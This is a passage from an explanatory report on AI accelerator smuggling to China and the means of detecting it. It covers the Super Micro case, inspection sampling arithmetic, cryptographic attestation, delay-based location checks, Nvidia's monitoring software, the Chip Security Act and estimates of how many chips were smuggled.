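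The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes reports a plea agreement dated 12 November that requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want them. The November date probably belongs to later paperwork, since both October reports place the plea on 8 October. Investigators could learn far more about where the real servers went from someone who handled the replicas than from the labels. The court is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027.

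Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two men. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). In June the court moved his trial from November to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might turn up documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes has since reported that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, but does not call this the trial date, so it is unclear whether the March date still holds. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

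Super Micro's independent directors finished an investigation in August 2026. They found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The finding about banned companies is compatible with the indictment, because the customer on paper was Company-1 and the alleged crime was what happened to the servers after the sale.

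### How many units an inspector needs to check

Suppose a share *p* of the servers on a list is missing, and an inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. The chance that all of them are present is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

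A sample of 59 works about as well at a site with 20,000 servers as at one with 2,000, which makes sampling attractive to an agency with few inspectors.

The calculation assumes that the inspector will recognise any bad unit they check. That holds for a missing server, but a replica with a valid label may go unnoticed. If *d* is the chance that checking a bad unit exposes it, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. When the inspector only reads labels and every replica has the right one, *d* is zero and so is the chance of detection, even if the inspector reads all 2,107. Turning on each unit checked would bring *d* close to one if the replicas don't work.

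The table gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad unit.

| Share of listed units that are missing or fake | Units missing, inspector reads labels | Replicas with valid labels, inspector reads labels | Replicas with valid labels, inspector turns units on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | No sample is large enough | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | No sample is large enough | 59 |
| 20% | 14 | No sample is large enough | 14 |
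| 50% | 5 | No sample is large enough | 5 |
| 100% | 1 | No sample is large enough | 1 |

If all the servers in the August count were replicas, turning on one would have been enough to find a fake. If half were real, turning on five would have given a 97% chance of finding one. Large-scale diversion is therefore easy to detect with the right test, but a smuggler who moves only 1% of a site's servers is much harder to catch.

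A closer look at the labels falls in between. Suppose a trained inspector notices signs of tampering on three replicas in ten. If every unit in a warehouse were a replica, examining nine labels would give a 96% chance of spotting at least one. If only 5% were replicas, the inspector would need to examine 199 labels for about the same chance.

All of these figures assume a random sample. If the host leads inspectors to a convenient row, or learns the chosen serial numbers well before the visit, the formula no longer applies. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves after they arrive.

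Reviews of paperwork have the same limits. In 2024, during an internal probe after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling was already under way. A random sample of 11 transactions would have a 95% chance of including one that involved diversion only if about 24% of all the transactions did. The reviewer would also have had to recognise it, and prosecutors allege that the conspirators had prepared false documents to prevent that.

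### Testing the equipment and the people

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the indictment that inspectors should physically check that the equipment works, examine labels and stickers for tampering, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with the names the company sent in advance. The last check is meant to catch the kind of impersonation that prosecutors accuse Sun of. It takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the inspectors confirm the names with someone other than the host.

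Turning servers on takes more effort. Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in a warehouse, and a server with eight accelerators draws several kilowatts, so an ordinary storage building may only be able to run a few at a time. If each test took 15 minutes, 59 tests would take almost 15 hours. A practical inspector would read many labels and turn on a handful of machines, which is enough to catch the substitution of most or all of the servers but not a small shortfall.

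A server that starts up may also have fewer accelerators than it should, or different ones, so the inspector still has to check what is inside. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming a chip's identity with cryptographic proof that it generates while powered on.

A genuine buyer has little reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of accelerators in boxes, because they lose value quickly as newer models appear. Inspectors could reasonably ask when the stored servers would go into a data centre, and then call the data centre's owner to confirm the lease. Prosecutors allege that the leases in this case were false, so that call might have revealed more than counting the servers did.

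### Inspecting by video

Video is cheaper than a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms. In one, fixed cameras inside the facility stream live video to the auditor. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. They rate both forms as medium in effectiveness and on-site inspection as high.

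The main new danger is synthetic video. Software can now generate a convincing picture of a facility in real time, and a remote auditor can't physically inspect anything. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want the auditor to control an encrypted video stream and make unpredictable requests. Fixed cameras should carry a cryptographic certificate that identifies which device made the recording, and each should be in view of another camera so that tampering would be seen. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use would be ideal but are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial model that has certificates but could not confirm that it stamps its footage with a time and location.

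A video walkthrough that showed only labels would have missed the replicas, as the August count did. Opening a server on camera would have been more likely to expose them. Fixed cameras have the advantage of recording between inspections. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors' most vivid evidence came from cameras that were running before the inspector arrived. A camera over the loading dock might also have recorded the real servers leaving, but it would have had to be in the right building from the day of delivery, and somebody would have had to watch the footage or know which days to search.

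The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on a much wider range of information about each state. Avellar and Grunewald argue that chip inspections should likewise be one part of a larger system. An inspector at Company-1's warehouse could at best discover that the servers were not there, so finding out that they were in China required other evidence.

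### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS ask owners to send in chips for inspection. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A chip that failed to arrive, came late or showed signs of tampering would trigger an investigation. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

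This approach deals with the central weakness of the August count because the owner has to produce a specific accelerator, which an empty replica doesn't contain. By the same sampling arithmetic as before, if half of a company's accelerators were missing, five requests would give a 97% chance that the company could not honestly meet at least one.

Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but the evidence is imperfect because a cargo flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. A smuggler would still have to find one chip among thousands, remove it from a working server in China and get it through customs twice within two days. The proposal would also require a well-known courier, whose records would make it harder to hide where the parcel was sent from.

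Owners would have to take chips out of working servers. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. The extra burden depends on how many chips BIS requests. A site with 2,107 servers of eight accelerators each would hold 16,856 accelerators and, at that rate, replace about 76 a year. Fifty-nine return requests would increase that number by more than three-quarters, though they would affect only 0.35% of the site's accelerators. BIS could lend substitutes from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

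The change would be harder for the embassies, which would need secure storage, a standard procedure and staff who can identify an accelerator. Staff who only read the serial number would repeat the inspectors' mistake, because someone could move the number from one chip to another or send a replica with the right markings. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the cost by starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

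The other difficulty is keeping the registry current. BIS can ask for a chip only if it knows who has it, and some foreign resellers and governments may not cooperate. BIS would also need to be careful when someone fails to produce a chip, because it may have broken down or be stuck at customs.

### Who would carry out the inspections

BIS has too few resources to visit every large buyer. Avellar and Grunewald attribute its difficulties largely to a small budget and outdated technology. According to The Next Web, its budget rose by 23% for fiscal year 2026, with money set aside for semiconductor enforcement. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still fall short. These sums also cover licensing and the rest of the agency's work, so they are a poor guide to how many officers can inspect servers abroad or how many sites they can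 visit in a year.

The November 2026 licence rule adds to the demand for checks, because each new licence gives BIS another claim to verify. Avellar and Grunewald recommend reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports and using cheaper checks for the rest.

Companies could do more of the checking, and BIS could require it as a condition of export. Nvidia was already tightening its checks on servers by July, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). But a seller's own staff may undermine its checks, as prosecutors allege the Nvidia manager did in the Keelung case and Liaw and Chang did at Super Micro.

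Avellar and Grunewald instead propose a system, which does not yet exist, of independent auditors accredited by BIS. Outside auditors would be less exposed to pressure from a seller's executives, but they could also become "friendly" if the companies under audit chose and paid them. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and sending its own officers, unannounced, to repeat a few of the inspections.

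## Electronic identities and location checks

Recent Nvidia chips carry an electronic identity that is far harder to copy than a sticker. An auditor can check that identity over a network, without visiting the site, and use the reply time to estimate how far away the chip could be.

### A key instead of a label

Anyone who can read a printed serial number can copy it, but the private key fused into an accelerator is designed never to leave the chip. The chip outputs only signatures, which are numbers it computes from the key and a message, and nobody can feasibly derive the key from a signature. Removing an accelerator from a server also removes its key, even if every sticker stays in place.

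Attestation has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, usually together with measurements of its own firmware.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The verifier confirms that the manufacturer issued a certificate for that public key.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise someone could record a genuine reply and play it back after the chip had gone.

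Nvidia describes its own version in an introduction to Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of accelerators. A program on the server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces for each firmware build and returns a pass or fail. The software runs this check daily or on demand.

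Passing the check shows that a genuine chip with that key was switched on and connected when it replied, but not who owns the chip. The replica servers in the Super Micro case, with their swapped labels, could not have passed.

According to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main weakness is that someone might extract a chip's private key, and another device could then answer in the chip's place. They are worried about governments with large budgets, and extraction would be much harder for a trading company. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler would also have to repeat the extraction for every chip, unless a design flaw exposed many keys at once.

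### Which chips can do it

Nvidia's support for attestation depends on the chip's generation and on how the owner runs it. Intel (2026) documents remote attestation for the H100 (Hopper generation) and the newer B200 (Blackwell generation) as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the machine's operator. The Fleet Intelligence software works outside that mode, and Nvidia's setup guide, *RPM Installation*, limits the software's attestation to Blackwell and newer chips. It can monitor Hopper chips but not attest them, and Nvidia does not list the older A100 as supported at all.

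Most of the accelerators that prosecutors have named in smuggling cases are A100s, H100s and H200s. Of the chips identified in those cases, only the B300s in the Keelung indictment belong to a generation that Fleet Intelligence can attest.

It is unclear whether any Huawei accelerator supports attestation that an outsider can verify. If one does, Huawei would control the certificates, so a foreign verifier would have to rely on Huawei to say which keys it had issued. American investigators therefore could not use this method to trace Ascend chips without Huawei's help.

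### Location from signal delay

To turn an identity check into a location check, the verifier sends the challenge from a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signals have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The reply must be signed because otherwise any computer near the server could send it.

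The delay sets only an upper limit on distance. Cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the limit, unless the verifier knows how long signing takes and can subtract it.

The required reply time depends on the distance to the border. The table gives rough distances from four cities to the nearest part of mainland China, including the island of Hainan, and the shortest possible round-trip time over fibre.

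| Landmark server | Distance to China | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,850 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 ms |
| Taipei | 180 km | 2 ms |

A chip that answers the Singapore server in 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Microwave links carry signals about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a cautious verifier would cut the times in the table by a third. The 10-millisecond chip would still pass. In Taipei the margin is so small that a slow signing process could make the test useless.

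A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the Singapore server waits 30 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be elsewhere in Singapore on a congested connection. The sensible rule is to require a fast reply from the owner and treat anything else as a reason to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader could add delay to hide a chip's location, but this works only if the verifier accepts slow replies. They also warn that unusually fast private lines could make a distant chip seem closer if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. The verifier can avoid this error by using the speed of light as the limit, since no line can carry a signal faster. An adversary who took control of a landmark server could falsify the timing itself, which is harder to guard against. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network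 of landmarks near high-risk countries, so that the result does not depend on one machine.

The measurement is coarse even when nobody tampers with it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Proving by delay alone that a chip is within 20 miles of a landmark would require a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. The result could support a claim that chips are in Malaysia, but it could not confirm which of two neighbouring data centres holds them. It also can't show who is using the chips, so it doesn't help enforce the new limits on remote customers.

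Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already works on the H100. Hopper hardware can therefore support the method, although Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips. They cite estimates by Brass and Aarne of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. Expense is a weak objection to the method because this is little compared with the price of the hardware, such as the roughly $185,000 for an H200 baseboard in the Houston case.

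### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as a convenience for data-centre operators. It described the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia made the software generally available for free in 2026.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It reports power use, temperature, how busy the accelerators are, memory and network faults, and driver and firmware versions. The agent has read-only access, so it cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

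According to TechSpot, the operator sees all this on a dashboard that shows the physical location of the accelerators. But as Nvidia describes it, the dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" by the site where the customer enrolled them, so a zone may show only where the customer says the machines are. Communication delays are a better test of location, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence also uses them to judge whether chips are at authorised sites.

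On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds", companies that rent out accelerators, based outside the United States. The company said it aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

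Nvidia has not given enough detail to show how much this changes. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no start date, did not list the chips it would cover and did not explain what would happen to a customer who refused. Nvidia said the software monitors more than 100,000 accelerators but did not say how many it has sold. Those monitored are probably a small share of the total, since Nvidia has written of running hundreds of thousands in its own cloud alone.

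The operator also still controls the agent, and in a diversion case the operator may be the suspect. On Blackwell chips, the signature protects the identity check even if the operator is dishonest, but reports on Hopper chips lack that protection and are little more trustworthy than an inventory the customer typed up. Nvidia seems to accept that software is not enough, because it says it will continue its own post-shipment verifications.

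Honest customers will bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rule. He was less concerned about the software and said his company would install it if that helped customers win approval.

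### Trackers inside shipments

Checks that depend on a response from the chip cannot track it on the way to the data centre, because an accelerator in a crate has no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that delay-based verification would miss a diversion in transit.

A separate tracker can fill part of this gap because it has its own battery and radio. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. According to its sources, the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers, and agents had hidden devices in the packaging and sometimes in the servers.

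A tracker of this kind can provide direct evidence of where the goods went after they left the last honest company in the chain, which several of the prosecutions lacked. It can also lead agents to a warehouse they did not know about. But it follows the box or server it is in, so agents lose track of the accelerators if someone repacks them. Reuters also described a court filing in which one alleged smuggler told another to look carefully for trackers, so at least some smugglers expect them.

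The larger limitation of hidden trackers is that agents have to choose the shipment before it leaves, which requires a suspicious buyer, an informant or an odd document. Trackers are therefore much more useful for developing a lead than for finding a smuggler whom nobody suspects.

### A registry of chips and owners

Electronic checks are much more useful if the verifier knows which chips should reply and from where. Avellar and Grunewald want a central BIS registry for random returns, which would also let officials compare companies' reports and look for patterns of diversion. For example, if an exporter reported selling 1,000 accelerators to a reseller but the reseller's customers registered only 700, BIS would know which 300 to ask about.

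*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry for a different purpose, to help governments halt dangerous AI training. The plan also includes chain-of-custody records and location checks after sale. Scher and Thiergart, also writing with international agreements in mind, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, that covert sites may be hard to detect, and that developers may learn to spread training across many small sites.

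One way to track chips is to locate them at an early point, such as the factory, and monitor them from then on. This would work best for chips not yet made. A registry of chips already in use would have to start with owners' declarations, and someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to declare them.

A registry should list each chip's public key alongside its printed serial number. Two machines responding with the same key from different countries would then trigger an immediate alert. The registry could also show which customer last held a chip that has stopped responding.

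Someone would still have to record every resale, and if the registry were wrong about many honest owners, inspectors would go to the wrong places. One solution is to make the seller legally responsible for a chip until the buyer registers it. American authorities could impose this rule more easily on exporters than on a small reseller abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to turning some of these ideas into law. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025 (text at Congress.wiki), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The sponsors later loosened that requirement. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several alternatives, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips, and timed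 signals to a landmark server.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the indictment unsealed the week before. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives Commerce a year to require a mechanism for detecting diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the alternatives in the bill as allowing Commerce to choose just one.

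If that reading is right, Commerce could satisfy the law with audits alone, without requiring manufacturers to change their chips. Rehman mainly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. The Super Micro indictment, which helped the bill through committee, describes how a dishonest host can allegedly use that time.

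Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, offered a version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence package. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December. Faisal describes the current version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

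Supporters argue that export controls are of little use if nobody can tell where the chips go. FDD Action, which lobbies for a harder line on China, urged committee members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to back measures that detect and prevent smuggling. In a statement released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, John Moolenaar said the bill would make American technology harder to steal. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, which is less than 3% of the budget that the administration has requested for BIS for 2027.

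The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, the bill's Democratic sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

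Less than three weeks after that interview, Nvidia announced that it would make its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. It is therefore hard to defend calling location checks "infeasible", at least for Blackwell chips in a connected data centre. It is fairer to call them untested, because nobody has published results showing how often such a system raises false alarms or how well it withstands attempts to defeat it.

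Nvidia's most developed public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in backdoor or kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. He distinguished such features from optional software that the user controls. The argument is strong against a remote off-switch but weaker against a location check, which only has to return a signed number. It also fits Nvidia's policy less well now, because the software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

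China objects to tracking as a threat to its own security. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese customers have reason to worry about hardware that reports to a company under American jurisdiction, even if it reports only its location. Tracking could also reduce Nvidia's sales in China, because buyers who distrust it could switch to Huawei. Faisal reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

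### When a chip does not answer

A key in the silicon lasts as long as the chip. But a verifier can check it only if the manufacturer built in the feature, the chip is running and connected, and its operator allows the check or is under legal pressure to do so. Unlike a uranium particle on a wall, the key is of no use to an inspector who does not already have access to the machine.

The verifier's own log is more like a persistent trace. If a chip responds from Kuala Lumpur every day for six months and then stops, the log still shows the date and place of its last response, and the operator can't delete it. But the log covers only chips that someone enrolled in advance, and it can't show where a chip went after it stopped responding, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

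Lost contact can still be informative when many chips stop responding at once. At the normal replacement rate, a site with 2,107 eight-accelerator servers would lose about 76 accelerators a year to faults. If 400 stopped responding in the same week, hardware failure would be a very unlikely explanation. A dishonest owner could stay within the normal rate by moving a few chips at a time, but would then need years to divert as many as the Tampa defendants allegedly shipped in about four months.

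Smugglers may choose chips without the feature, which is a serious concern for the next few years because so many Hopper and older chips are in circulation. Ansari cites an estimate that more ambitious controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Attestation already exists on Blackwell, but it too will spread only as fast as owners replace their hardware.

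However, a buyer in China who wants only untracked chips has to settle for older models, which do less work for the same electricity, and the supply of those models will shrink. Ansari argues more generally that hardware controls need to make tampering evident, not impossible. By that standard, a control still works if breaking it exposes the person responsible.

That person is most likely a middleman. A data centre in China can ignore a missed check because American investigators can't reach it. The company in Malaysia or Singapore that signed for the servers has to explain why they never came online, and it usually wants to buy more. If Super Micro had required each batch that Company-1 bought to respond to a location check from its declared site within a month of delivery, the rule would have been too late for the first batch. But it could have stopped the second if the people who saw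 the missing replies had the authority to refuse the order.

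## Estimating the chips that nobody has found

Location checks cover only enrolled chips, and prosecutors can charge only the smuggling they know about, so any total for the AI accelerators that have reached China illegally is an estimate. Estimates range from 10,000 chips in one year to more than a million over two years.

### Seizures as a sample

A seizure is evidence that smugglers used a route, but it doesn't show how many chips they had already sent along it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs officers found the chips inside 30 servers. That suggests a flow of about 300 smuggled servers if officers catch one in ten, or 3,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Nobody knows the true rate, and a rise in seizures could mean more smuggling or just more inspections.

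Seizures probably overrepresent careless smugglers. A better-run operation might have avoided the paperwork errors and the informant in the Houston case. Teardowns are similarly biased toward the chips that analysts can get, such as the few Ascend cards that TechInsights obtained.

Counts of documented chips are very low. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the flow.

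Interviews with smugglers suggest a much larger trade. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, and that each provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Those deals total at least $800 million, about 60 times the value of the shipments C4ADS found. Smugglers may exaggerate to attract customers, but much of the trade is clearly missing from public records.

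A fairer sample would have to come from inside China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts China with Russia, where researchers uncovered chip smuggling because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware. Nobody does the equivalent in China. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit what it can investigate on the mainland.

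### Extrapolating from known cases

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS describes the method as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this to get a spread of totals. The model has two pathways. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and send some to China. The weakest inputs are the number of fronts and the size of their orders, because little data exists on either.

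As a rough check, the two researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers could have been advertising the same servers. In October 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate is 11 times that number, mainly because journalists had since reported much larger deals.

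Later estimates mostly use a different unit, the "H100-equivalent". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. By this measure, 100 of the older A100s count as about 32 H100s, and 100 of the newer B200s as about 250. An estimate can therefore rise because smugglers moved more chips or because they switched to faster ones.

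ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025, which gave 452,000 H100-equivalents. Any error in the CNAS model carries over into this total.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch reached this figure by estimating the quantity in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

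For the supply side, Epoch listed the public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data-centre company, account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result was about 530,000.

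The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, a total of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies that roughly 130,000 were both detected and delivered. If only 10% of smuggling is detected, the same 130,000 implies a total of 1.3 million. If 80% is detected, the total is about 160,000. Epoch gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. It reasonably argues that detection should be easier than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, but this argument doesn't establish a specific rate.

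To estimate resales, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each of which might sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five vendors would sell 120,000 chips a year at 1,600 each, but only 15,000 at 200 each. For part of 2025, Epoch raised the upper limit per vendor to 40,000 chips because of reporting by the Financial Times. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper used contracts, company documents and interviews to trace $1 billion of sales made in three months. The resale estimate came out higher, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

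| Estimate | Period | Central value | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Number of front companies and size of their orders |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (378,000 chips) | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents | The CNAS figure is a sound base for projecting 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Share of smuggling that comes to light |

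The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The two sides of Epoch's estimate also overlap, since five of the reported cases appear in both lists. Epoch averaged the two sides to get a narrower final range, and that narrowing is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

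A single new report can also change the estimates. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China with help from a Megaspeed executive. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the number is right, these shipments were larger than all the allegations on Epoch's list combined and about half of Epoch's median chip count.

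All these figures are for chips physically inside China. Chinese companies also rent restricted accelerators in other countries, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That share can't be compared directly with Epoch's estimate of one third.

### A gap in the customs records

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no journalist or prosecutor has found a smuggler. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

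Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction. Selling the chips is legal in China, so the importer has less reason to misdescribe them than the exporter in Malaysia does. Epoch's figures for Super Micro imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, at which the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

The weak point is the assumption that smuggling explains the gap. According to a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis of Chinese trade data, trade through Hong Kong traditionally pushed US import figures above the exports China reported. Something similar could happen here because customs offices generally record an import by where the goods were made and an export by where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in one country's figures and not the other's. Ordinary mismatches are seldom as large as six to one, so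 smuggling probably explains part of the gap. But the figures may include servers that needed no licence, and they miss accelerators that both sides recorded as something else.

### How much has reached a court

Faisal gives a total of $974 million for four federal cases. It is the sum of four amounts that measure different things.

| Case | Amount | What the amount measures | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
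| Tampa | $3.89 million | Wire transfers from China | 400 allegedly exported |
| Houston | $160 million | Purchases that Hsu agreed to make | 1,776 believed to have reached China |
| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | About 16,000 |
| Lui | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | About 8,500 |

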